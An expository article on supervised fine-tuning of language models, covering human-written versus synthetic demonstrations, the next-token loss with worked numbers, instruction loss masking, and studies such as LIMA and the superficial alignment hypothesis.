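# Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations for instruction following: human-written and synthetic data

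## What demonstrations are and who writes them

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a stage of training that turns a language model from a program that continues text into one that answers requests. The model learns from thousands or millions of example requests, each paired with a good response to imitate. People wrote most of these responses at first, but language models now write most of them.

### What a model does before fine-tuning

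A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, it picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are the numbers inside it. A model whose name ends in "405B" has 405 billion parameters. In pretraining, a developer runs the model over an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. The result is called a base model.

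A base model may well continue a question with another question, because pretraining does not mark questions as things to answer, and on web pages one question often follows another, as in a quiz or an exam paper. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy.

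Lambert's example is an illustration, but OpenAI published a real one in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model with extra training in following instructions. OpenAI showed how each model responded to the request "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." InstructGPT began to explain that people went to the moon. GPT-3 wrote "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", followed by similar lines about relativity, the Big Bang and evolution. That is a reasonable continuation, since a page containing one such line is probably a list of them. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment research, made this point in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that GPT-3 was guessing at a pattern, as if the request were "text on a random webpage".

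A user can get round the problem by writing text whose natural continuation is the answer, such as "The capital of the United States is". But a base model is also bad at stopping. Lambert gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", and it correctly supplied George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a deadline under an internet gambling law, the rights of plant breeders and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, an openly documented model that has been through the later stages of training, gave Bush's name and dates in office in two sentences, then stopped.

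### Demonstrations, and where SFT comes in training

A demonstration is an instruction paired with a response that the model learns to imitate. The instruction can be a question, an order, or a long passage with a request to summarise it. Many papers call the two parts the "prompt" and the "completion". A demonstration can be a single exchange or a whole conversation. Ali Ghodsi, chief executive of the data company Databricks, explained the purpose of one such collection in Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023): "We're trying to show the model how to behave."

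SFT further trains a model to predict the responses in a set of demonstrations, token by token. It is also called instruction tuning. Lambert treats the two terms as equivalent, while *An Overview of Instruction Tuning Data* uses "instruction tuning" only when the data describes the task in words, rather than giving just inputs and outputs.

Training usually starts with pretraining, where the model learns language and facts from general text. SFT then trains it to respond to requests. Preference training follows, in which people or models compare responses to the same instruction and the developer trains the model to produce responses more like the preferred ones. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a second model that predicts people's preferences, or from an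 automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is right.

These stages can overlap or repeat. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with a round of SFT, then reinforcement learning, then a second, larger round of SFT, then more reinforcement learning. It still helps to do some SFT near the start, because the later stages mostly work by grading the model's own attempts at a request, and there is little to grade if the model writes more exam questions instead of answering. Lambert says that most later methods cannot run at all unless the model has some basic ability to follow instructions.

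### Two authors, not one

The instruction and the response can have different authors, and failing to distinguish them causes a good deal of confusion. "Synthetic data" can mean that a model wrote the instructions, the responses, or both. The definitions that matter for SFT depend on who wrote the response. A demonstration is human-written if a person wrote the response and synthetic if a language model generated it, regardless of who wrote the instruction.

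We judge who wrote a demonstration by its response, mainly because the response is the part the model learns to produce. It also takes most of the labour to write. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that prompts average 37 tokens and responses 214 in OpenAssistant Conversations, a dataset in which volunteers wrote both sides of the dialogue. If anything, these lengths understate the difference in labour, because far more people can ask how a vaccine works than can write a correct and readable answer.

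Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025), in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, list the two authors separately for a dozen existing datasets. Three of them cover the combinations that occur in their list:

| Who wrote the instruction | Who wrote the response | Dataset | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Databricks employees) | People (Databricks employees) | Dolly | 15,011 demonstrations |
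| People (visitors to a free chat website) | 25 different language models | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 conversations |
| A language model (OpenAI's GPT-3.5) | The same model | Alpaca | 52,002 demonstrations |

None of the twelve datasets pairs model-written instructions with human-written responses. This is probably because the developer would save money only on the instructions and would still have to pay people to write the responses, which cost more.

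The responses in a dataset can easily be replaced while the instructions are kept, as happened with LMSYS-Chat-1M. Zheng and colleagues collected its conversations between April and August 2023, mostly with Vicuna, a small open model that was the website's default. They suggested that the prompts were valuable on their own and that other researchers could have better models answer them again. Ma and colleagues dropped the original responses, removed toxic and duplicate requests, and had two newer models answer the remaining 453,889 instructions. As before, the instructions are human and the demonstrations are synthetic, but different models wrote the responses.

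The labels in the table only record who produced the final text. Alpaca's recipe started from 175 instruction-response pairs that people wrote, which the model was given as examples when it generated new ones. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that this model had itself been instruction-tuned. So Alpaca drew on human writing, even though no person wrote its 52,002 responses.

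Older collections are hard to classify as human-written or synthetic for a different reason. Many of their developers took existing benchmarks for tasks such as translation or question answering and used templates to turn each item into an instruction and an output. People usually wrote the templates and software filled them in, so arguably no one wrote the outputs in response to those instructions.

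### Responses that people only ranked

The phrase "human data" is even more confusing, because it can mean responses that people wrote or people's choices between responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, used both. Contractors wrote demonstrations for an SFT dataset of about 13,000 prompts and ranked model outputs for a separate dataset of 33,000 prompts. The paper calls all of this "our human data".

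In the ranked dataset, the model writes the responses and humans only judge them. A person writing a response can include a fact, tone or approach that the model would never have come up with, but a person ranking two responses has to choose one of them, even if both are long-winded.

Ziems and colleagues describe the standard format for preference data as a prompt with two model responses, one preferred over the other. Dataset summaries do not always make clear who wrote the responses. Zheng and colleagues mark both OpenAssistant Conversations and a well-known Anthropic dataset "yes" for human preference, although people chose between model responses for Anthropic's dataset and both wrote and rated the responses for OpenAssistant's. Press coverage has been unclear about this too. Search Engine Journal described OpenAI's method as "human evaluated question and answer training" and said that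 Databricks had taken a similar approach with Dolly, when Databricks had copied only the human writing.

Model responses that people have judged can also become demonstrations. Zheng and colleagues took 39,000 conversations with open models, selected by users' votes, and fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 7B on them under the name "Upvote". This was ordinary SFT on synthetic demonstrations, because models wrote the responses and users only filtered them.

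### Teachers, students and judges

When one model writes the responses that another is trained on, the first is called the teacher and the second the student. Ma and colleagues, for example, used the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct as a teacher for students of 7 to 13 billion parameters. This is commonly called distillation. The term usually implies a stronger teacher and a smaller student, but neither is required, and a model can also write responses for its own further training.

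Comparing student models means grading open-ended text, which rarely has a single right answer. A popular method is to show a grader two models' responses to the same instruction and ask which is better. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. In *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), five of the project's student members compared the model with its teacher, without knowing which model had written which response. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and its teacher won 89, giving Alpaca a win rate of just over 50%.

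A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing which model it was measured against. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time. They preferred the same InstructGPT model only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples to help it follow instructions.

Human grading is slow, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores responses or picks the better of two. According to Lambert, this became workable with models of GPT-4's class, which scored responses much more consistently than earlier models. Its judgments call for caution when the judge and the teacher are similar models, because a judge may give higher scores to responses in its own style. Human graders have biases too, and *An Overview of Instruction Tuning Data* concludes that there is no clear gold standard.

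Two benchmarks come up constantly in this field:

- MT-Bench measures the quality of conversation: a model answers 80 multi-turn items in eight categories, and GPT-4 scores its responses from 1 to 10.
- IFEval measures obedience to instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words.

For a sense of the MT-Bench scale, Zheng and colleagues report 3.95 for the Llama 2 7B base model and 6.27 for Meta's chat version of it. IFEval needs no judge, which removes one source of bias, but it is a narrow test because a response can satisfy every checkable constraint and still be useless.

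### From human to model authors

In Lambert's account, people were originally the only source of responses good enough to train on, and they wrote most of InstructGPT's demonstrations. Soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, human-written datasets of around 10,000 examples were still among the best available. The synthetic dataset Alpaca appeared in March 2023, a month before Databricks released a dataset its employees had written, and for a while both approaches were in use. By late 2024, Tülu 3 used about a million demonstrations, mostly synthetic, with responses from several leading models. Ziems and colleagues wrote in 2026 that people do not usually write instruction-response pairs from scratch because it takes so much labour. Lambert writes that synthetic responses have "largely won" in SFT, with some exceptions among the hardest reasoning problems. Outside SFT, leading companies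 still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and people still have to create benchmarks and their correct answers.

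## How fine-tuning reuses next-token prediction

Fine-tuning uses nearly the same training procedure as pretraining, whether people or models wrote the responses. The model is still trained to predict the next token, and the main change is the text it trains on.

### One demonstration in training

A demonstration might pair the instruction "Where is the Louvre?" with the response "Paris, France". Software first puts the two into a chat template, a fixed layout with one marker to open the user's turn, another to open the assistant's, and a third to end the response. It then splits the formatted text into tokens. The response might become four tokens: "Paris", the comma, "France" and the end-of-response marker.

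The model then processes the whole sequence in a forward pass and, at every position, assigns a probability to each token that could come next. It does not generate any text at this stage. Even if it gives "In" a higher probability than the demonstration's "Paris", the next prediction still follows the demonstration's words. SFT therefore trains the model on text from another source rather than on its own output, which *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) calls "off-policy".

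The training program turns the probabilities of the four response tokens into a loss, a number that is high when the model gave those tokens low probabilities. It then computes the gradient, which measures how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In practice, it averages the loss over a batch of demonstrations before each step.

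When someone later uses the model, software puts their request into the same template and opens the assistant's turn. The model continues from there until it produces the end marker and the software stops it. The model therefore has to learn to predict the end marker, which is why the marker counts as part of the response.

### What differs from pretraining

*Pearl-Chat* (2026) trained a chat model for Luganda, a language of Uganda, first for 3,000 steps on general text with a loss on every token. It then trained the model for 1,000 steps on conversations with the same loss, but counted only the assistant's tokens and the end marker.

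Leaving the instruction out of the loss in this way is called loss masking. The model still reads the masked tokens and uses them to predict the response, but it isn't trained to produce them. For example, *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics* (2026) describes training data with extra "pause" tokens scattered through the responses. When the pauses are masked, the model learns to predict the ordinary words that come after them but isn't directly trained to produce the pauses themselves.

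The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, is usually lower than in pretraining because fine-tuning adjusts a model that already works. Ouyang and colleagues used about 0.000005 for the largest InstructGPT model, with batches of 8 demonstrations, after trying five rates. Advice on batch size varies. *Unveiling the Secret Recipe* (Pareja, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned models of 3 to 7 billion parameters and got better benchmark scores from low rates with batches of thousands of demonstrations than from the more usual 128. *Tune for Retention* found that low rates with small batches worked well, but it allowed only two passes over the data, and smaller batches mean more steps per pass.

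Pretraining and fine-tuning also differ in the number of passes, or epochs, they make over the data. A pretraining corpus is so large that the model can go through most of it only once or a few times, while a set of demonstrations is small enough to repeat. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) made one pass over 150,000 demonstrations, two over a cleaned version of Alpaca, and five over LIMA, a carefully chosen set of about 1,000 demonstrations.

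### The loss, with a worked example

Write x for the instruction and y₁ to y_T for the tokens of the response. The SFT loss is the negative sum of the log-probabilities of the response tokens, each conditioned on the instruction and on the response tokens before it:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and the logarithm is the natural one. A token that the model was certain of costs nothing, and the cost grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. With some invented probabilities for the Louvre response, the sum looks like this:

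| Response token | Probability | Loss | One minus the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| Comma | 0.25 | 1.386 | 0.75 |
| "France" | 0.8 | 0.223 | 0.2 |
| End marker | 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.9 |

The total is 4.61. The four probabilities multiply to 0.01, which is the probability the model gives to the whole response, and the negative logarithm of 0.01 is also 4.61. So lowering the loss and making the demonstration more probable are the same thing.

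Dividing the total loss by the four tokens gives a mean loss of 1.15. Perplexity is the exponential of that mean, here 3.16. On average, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 3.16 tokens at each step. Low perplexity means the model assigns the text high probability, and people's writing usually has higher perplexity than text from language models. Perplexities are comparable only between models that split text into tokens the same way.

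Training usually minimises an average loss, and averaging over tokens gives longer passages more weight. In a response with 900 tokens of reasoning followed by a 100-token answer, the answer gets only a tenth of the weight. *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) instead averages the loss over the reasoning and the answer separately and gives each half the weight. That work trains student models on a teacher's probabilities as well as its text, but the same arithmetic applies to ordinary SFT.

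### Why the least expected tokens pull hardest

Inside the model, every token in the vocabulary gets a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If z_k is the score of token k and p_k its probability, the gradient of the loss at one position is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y]$$

The last term is the "one-hot" target, which is 1 for the demonstration's token y and 0 for every other token. The gradient for y is its probability minus one, so a training step raises y's score in proportion to one minus its probability, the quantity in the last column of the table. The step lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability.

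The end marker, at 0.1, gets an upward push of 0.9, while "France", at 0.8, gets only 0.2. The marker's push is four and a half times as large, even though the loss counts both tokens equally. This ratio is exact only for the scores, because the change in the parameters also depends on how the pushes travel back through the network. The difference is convenient for SFT because a base model already predicts many words well, so most of the push comes where a good response differs from what the model would have generated, such as stopping after two words.

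A wrong token can be surprising too. If the response gave the wrong city, that token might have a probability of 0.01 and would have a larger effect on the update than any token in the table. The loss doesn't distinguish between surprising tokens that are right and those that are wrong. *VCORE* (2025) raises this problem for model-written reasoning, which often contains made-up or irrelevant steps, and proposes weighting the tokens unequally. It also gives the case for equal weights, which provide an unbiased estimate of the gradient over the whole population of demonstrations, while any other weighting depends on someone's opinion about which tokens matter.

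### Why SFT copies its writers

Different people would respond to the same instruction in different ways. Let q(y | x) be the share of writers who would respond to x with y. Averaged over the writers, the loss is the sum over all responses of −q log p, where p is the model's probability for the response. Adding and subtracting q log q splits this into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \underbrace{-\sum_y q \log q}_{\text{entropy of the writers}} + \underbrace{\sum_y q \log \frac{q}{p_\theta}}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

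Entropy measures how much the writers' responses vary. It doesn't depend on the model's parameters, so training cannot change it. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from the writers', and it is zero only when the two are identical. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives each response exactly as often as the writers do. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same equivalence for machine learning models in general.

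Training to predict demonstrations can favor a model that gives worse answers. Suppose that 70% of writers answer a question correctly and 30% repeat a popular mistake. A model that reproduces these proportions is wrong 30% of the time and has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives the right answer 99% of the time has an average loss of 1.39, more than twice as high, because its loss is very large whenever the demonstration contains the mistake.

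The same applies to matters of taste. If half the writers use bullet points and half write paragraphs, the ideal SFT model does each half the time. Users can avoid some of this by having the model always pick its most probable response, which would be the correct one in the example, but this doesn't help where most of the writers were wrong.

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* that the copying is a problem even when every demonstration is correct. A maths problem can have millions of valid solutions that differ in method, wording or punctuation, and a user needs only one. The rule for what counts as correct may be fairly simple, while the way writers choose among correct answers may be extremely complicated. If a single question has ten correct answers, a writer might draw from any of 1,023 different sets of them. They prove that training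 by likelihood can fail in such cases, and present another method that learns to answer nearly as well as the demonstrator without matching the demonstrator's distribution.

These theorems concern constructed cases. A pretrained model already predicts human writing well, so SFT in practice may be far from the cases where likelihood fails. But the theorems show that good demonstrations do not guarantee a good result from this loss.

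In practice, nobody has the full distribution q. A dataset often has just one response to each instruction, and a large model could in principle reduce the training loss to nearly zero by memorising them all. It would then be a poor model of how the writers respond, despite fitting the dataset perfectly. Whether a model learns something general depends on what it carries over between similar instructions and on when training stops.

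### Whether to train on the instruction too

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reasons for masking instructions: the model is meant to answer questions, not ask them, so a loss on the instruction wastes training signal and may lead the model to memorise prompts. Masking also has a small privacy benefit. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that it made training instructions harder, though not impossible, to extract from a model.

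However, masking can exclude most of the data from the loss. The contractors' prompts for InstructGPT, many of which contained worked examples, averaged 437 tokens, while their demonstrations averaged 38. With masking, the loss on such data covers only about 8% of the tokens.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, compared the two approaches by fine-tuning the Llama 2 7B base model on seven datasets. They measured the average score on 18 standard language tasks and the win rate on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's responses with those of an older OpenAI model. Each cell gives the result with masking, then with the instruction included in the loss.

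| Training data | Examples | 18-task average | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 1,030 | 48.8 → 49.6 | 33.1 → 32.9 |
| Selection from Dolly | 2,996 | 46.6 → 49.0 | 13.4 → 15.1 |
| Selection from Alpaca | 5,305 | 45.3 → 47.5 | 16.3 → 19.5 |
| Larger selection from Dolly | 9,229 | 45.5 → 48.0 | 21.5 → 30.8 |
| Selection for MMLU, a knowledge test | 13,533 | 47.2 → 47.8 | 4.4 → 9.8 |
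| Selection for TyDi QA, a multilingual test | 13,533 | 48.2 → 48.7 | 5.1 → 10.1 |
| Selection for BBH, a reasoning test | 13,533 | 48.3 → 49.2 | 36.2 → 44.2 |

Training on the instruction gave better results almost everywhere, but the paper's headline improvement of over 100% is a rise from 4.4% to 9.8%, which is still poor for a chat model. The base model averaged 49.3 on the 18 tasks before any fine-tuning, and only the LIMA model trained on instructions beat that. The extra loss therefore mostly limited the damage from SFT rather than adding ability.

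The gains were largest where instructions were long and responses short, and they grew as the number of training examples fell. Shi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A model with few response tokens to learn from soon memorises them, and having to predict the instructions as well slows this down. Consistent with this, the models that also learned to predict instructions produced text that overlapped less with the training responses. Penalising a model's KL divergence from the base model, a more direct way to stop it drifting, protected scores on standard tasks but ruined chat ability. The LIMA model's win rate on a harder version of AlpacaEval fell from 2.58% to 0.06%.

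Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, tested the importance of length more directly by varying the weight on the instruction's loss from 0 (full masking) to 1. They used two versions of Alpaca with responses several times longer than the instructions, and a third in which they reversed many of the examples, so that the model read a response and had to produce the instruction. Outputs in the third version were about a twelfth as long as the inputs. The weight had a statistically significant effect only on this short-output data, where small weights worked best for multiple-choice questions and short answers, with gains of under two percentage points, and weights near 1 worked best for long answers, with gains of around twenty.

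OpenAI's fine-tuning service offered this setting, with a default of 0.01, until January 2024. Its documentation described the setting as a way to stabilise training when responses were short. Huerta-Enochian and Ko found that small weights made the loss less stable. They attributed the benefit to less overfitting and to parameters that stayed closer to the base model's.

The results so far suggest masking the instruction unless the responses are short or the examples few. Chatterjee and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with this rule. They gave the instruction and the response separate weights, each from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and trained 525 models from five base models and three datasets. Standard masking did not give the best average performance for any of the 15 pairs of model and dataset. Full loss on both the instruction and the response was best for one pair. The best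 weights beat standard masking by an average of 6.55% (relative).

That average is probably too high. It compares one fixed setting with the best of 35, and the best of 35 noisy results will be high partly by luck. For Mistral 7B on the largest dataset, the best setting put no weight on the instruction and a reduced weight on the response. This only multiplies the standard loss by a constant, which can change the size of the training steps but not which model minimizes the loss, yet it scored 1.57% better than standard masking. When Chatterjee and colleagues put the models through preference training, the gain was 8% if they chose the best weights again, but only 2.44% if they kept the weights they had already chosen. Still, six of the 15 gains were above 10%, which noise alone seems unlikely to explain.

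They also found that higher instruction weights tended to suit data with longer responses, which contradicts the two earlier papers. But this correlation rests on only three datasets, so the earlier evidence on length is stronger. For ordinary chat data, where responses are longer than instructions, masking remains a reasonable default, and the other options are worth testing if compute allows.

Masking can also apply to tokens within the response. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned*, shorten the instruction and choose which response tokens to train on, while the rest of the response stays visible as context. Making these choices together scored higher on a maths benchmark than making them separately, by 0.34 percentage points when they kept 90% of the tokens and by 1.66 points when they kept half.

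### Why a lower loss can mean a worse model

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's SFT models on their contractors' demonstrations for 16 epochs. The validation loss, measured on demonstrations held out of training, started to rise after the first epoch. This is the standard sign of overfitting, and the usual response is to stop training.

However, training for more epochs kept improving both the scores from their reward model, which predicts people's preferences, and the ratings from actual people. They chose their final SFT models by reward-model score because it predicted human preferences better than validation loss did.

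A model can get worse at predicting good responses while getting better at writing them, because validation loss measures the probability of one particular person's wording. Suppose that after many epochs the model has settled on answering the Louvre question with "Paris" and then stopping, and the probability of the comma that follows "Paris" in the demonstration has dropped from 0.25 to 0.01. The loss on that token rises from 1.39 to 4.61, but "Paris" is still a good answer, and a person grading it would not care that the demonstration also named the country. A more confident model also picks fewer odd tokens when it writes, which probably makes its responses better to read.

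This doesn't justify training every model for 16 epochs. The same team used only two epochs of SFT, with 10% pretraining data mixed in, for the models that went on to reinforcement learning. Their demonstration set was also small by current standards.

In other experiments too, lower loss did not mean a better model. When Pareja and colleagues compared training settings, higher loss early in training went with a better final model. In the LIMA experiment, Shi and colleagues found that training on instructions raised the loss on the training responses from 1.37 to 1.45 and lowered the loss on responses from another dataset from 1.32 to 1.17. These changes would usually count as a clear improvement in generalisation, but the two models' AlpacaEval win rates were practically the same.

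If the loss doesn't fall, something has probably broken. But to find out which of two working models gives better answers, a developer has to generate answers from both and grade them.

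## What demonstrations teach: behaviour, format and knowledge

A demonstration that gives Paris as the location of the Louvre could teach a model that fact. It could also teach the model to answer questions instead of continuing them, or to keep its answers short. The loss only measures how probable the response's tokens are, so researchers need experiments to find out which of these the model learns.

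*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis" that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, while SFT mostly teaches it which style and format to use with users. If that is right, a small set of demonstrations should be enough.

### LIMA's thousand examples

To test this, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 65B on 1,000 demonstrations totalling about 750,000 tokens. They took 400 question-and-answer pairs from Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow, 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit and 50 items from an existing collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted varied instructions but responses in a uniform style, so they dropped Stack Exchange answers that were short or in the first person.

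Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other systems on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's response at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, 65% of the time. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. LIMA also did better than a 65B version of Alpaca, which was trained on 52 times as many demonstrations.

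These figures count ties in LIMA's favour, and GPT-4's answer was still preferred 57% of the time. Even so, it is remarkable that fine-tuning on a thousand examples brought a base model anywhere near these products.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LIMA was less reliable than commercial models. An unlucky sample during decoding or an adversarial prompt often produced a weak response. They checked 50 responses and rated 25 as excellent and six as failures. LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

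LIMA's training data contained no conversations longer than one exchange, and in six of ten test conversations the model failed to follow the user's prompt within three exchanges. Adding 30 longer dialogues cut its failures from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Zhou and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that a model learns its abilities mostly in pretraining, since 30 dialogues are too few to teach conversation from nothing. The results also mean that a developer can't count on a behaviour that the demonstrations leave out, even if the base model is capable of it.

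"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" compared 7B models trained on increasing amounts of Stack Exchange data. Sixteen times as much data did not improve the helpfulness scores that ChatGPT gave the responses, but filtering the data for quality raised them by half a point on a six-point scale.

### How little a base model needs

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined token by token what fine-tuning changes. They had Llama 2 7B Chat respond to 1,000 instructions, always picking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's token. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens outside the top three were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember". The two models' choices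 mostly matched on words that carried facts.

This overstates how similar the models are, because the base model was always continuing the chat model's words. Once a response has opened with "Thank you for asking! The", a helpful answer is the natural continuation, but the base model might never have opened that way. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) add a comparison with chess in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. A weak chess program may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, yet working out which of the other 5% to change, and how, could be very complicated.

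Lin and colleagues also tried to get the same behaviour without fine-tuning. Their method, URIAL, puts a 1,011-token prompt before the user's request. The prompt contains a general description of an AI assistant and three worked examples. OpenAI's models graded the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with this prompt, compared with 4.44 for its developer's fine-tuned version. For the weaker Llama 2 7B, the prompt raised the average from 2.90 to 4.33, slightly below the chat version's 4.47.

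The grading may have favoured URIAL, because Lin and colleagues modelled the style of their three examples on ChatGPT's responses. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested more models on MT-Bench and found that URIAL trailed the official fine-tuned versions of most of them, especially on the second turn of a conversation. Lin and colleagues say that coding, maths and interactive agents may still need fine-tuning.

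Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on only the responses from LIMA's demonstrations, replacing every instruction with an empty string. An LLM judge compared this response-only model with one trained on the full demonstrations. The response-only model won 43.3% of the time, while the base model won 2.4% of the time against the same opponent.

Training on responses alone can't teach a model which response goes with which instruction, so the model must have learned that in pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues checked this by giving models an instruction with two responses, the right one and one taken from another instruction. The Llama 2 base model gave the right response the higher probability 80.4% of the time, and the fine-tuned model 77.4%. The base model can already match responses to instructions, but it gives a higher probability to other kinds of text, such as more questions,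 than to either response.

Even training on the wrong kind of response helped. Models fine-tuned only on poems or only on school maths problems won about 23% of comparisons, and they wrote ordinary prose when asked ordinary questions. A model fine-tuned on chess games mostly produced more chess games. Hewitt and colleagues then skipped training altogether and adjusted the base model's probabilities with three handwritten rules:

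- Raise the probability of stopping as the response gets longer.
- Change the probabilities of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts.
- Penalise tokens that have already appeared in the response.

With these rules, the base model won 24.4% of comparisons. It still lost heavily, and the paper concedes that only one of the three sample responses it prints is really good. But the rules contain no facts or examples, so it takes very little to get a base model to try to answer.

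### Instruction data in pretraining

These results would be much less surprising if the base models had already seen demonstrations in pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues point out that developers increasingly include instruction data in pretraining, and they could not rule this out for Llama 2. They therefore repeated their experiments on an early version of OLMo 7B, whose developers had not intentionally included such data. Its response-only model won 43.7% of comparisons, almost the same share as Llama 2's.

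That makes the older results fairly reliable, but results from newer base models are harder to interpret. If pretraining includes thousands of demonstrations, a model that behaves well after 1,000 more did not learn to do so from those 1,000 alone. The claim that ability comes from pretraining also becomes less informative, because pretraining now does some of what SFT used to do.

Lambert describes a related problem, in which some models improve on benchmarks after reinforcement learning with random rewards. This should only happen if their earlier training data contained something very similar to the test questions. He says such contamination has confounded many studies of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 base models.

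### Abilities that improve with more data

LIMA's scores stopped improving with more data, but they were ratings of how helpful a response seemed. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), which calls the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification", instead measured accuracy on standard tests, using models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. Performance on maths, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning followed a power law in the number of demonstrations, so it kept improving, but each gain took a larger addition of data than the last. In maths and multi-step reasoning, a handful of examples gave models the right style, but their accuracy was well below what they reached with more data.

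Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, reply that the original hypothesis never defined "knowledge" or "capabilities", so critics and supporters were testing different claims. They propose a measure called task complexity:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

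This is the length of the shortest program P that reaches a score of δ on task T when it can use a model with parameters θ. The program might contain a prompt, a compressed set of demonstrations to train on, or some extra parameters. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one with a pretrained model. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues report the shortest programs they found.

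Some of the programs were very short. One of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model to 72.2% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. None of the base models tested had scored above 29.6% without help. Pretraining was essential, since the 7B Olmo 3 reached 67.6% at best, compared with 1.1% for the same network with random parameters.

However, the later stages of training also contributed. For SmolLM3, a 3B model, the best GSM8K score reached was 58.4% from the pretrained model and 82.8% from the finished one. The later training included GSM8K's training problems, which could explain part of the gain.

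This version of the hypothesis is weaker, so it is easier to defend. It doesn't specify how short the program or how high the score must be, so a task can count as superficial at 72% even if reaching 83% takes far more data. That fits both sets of results. A few demonstrations make most of a base model's ability usable, but they don't bring out its best possible performance. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) similarly accepts that much of the change from base to chat model is stylistic, but finds that reasoning may be less superficial.

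SFT can also make a model's performance depend less on how an instruction is worded. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) trained models to judge whether a passage answers a search query, then measured how much their scores varied across rewordings of the instruction. Training cut this variation by 54–71% in Qwen 3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. It made no reliable difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, whose scores varied much less before training.

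### Imitating ChatGPT

If SFT mostly teaches style, a weak student trained on a strong teacher's responses should sound better than it is. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues found this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

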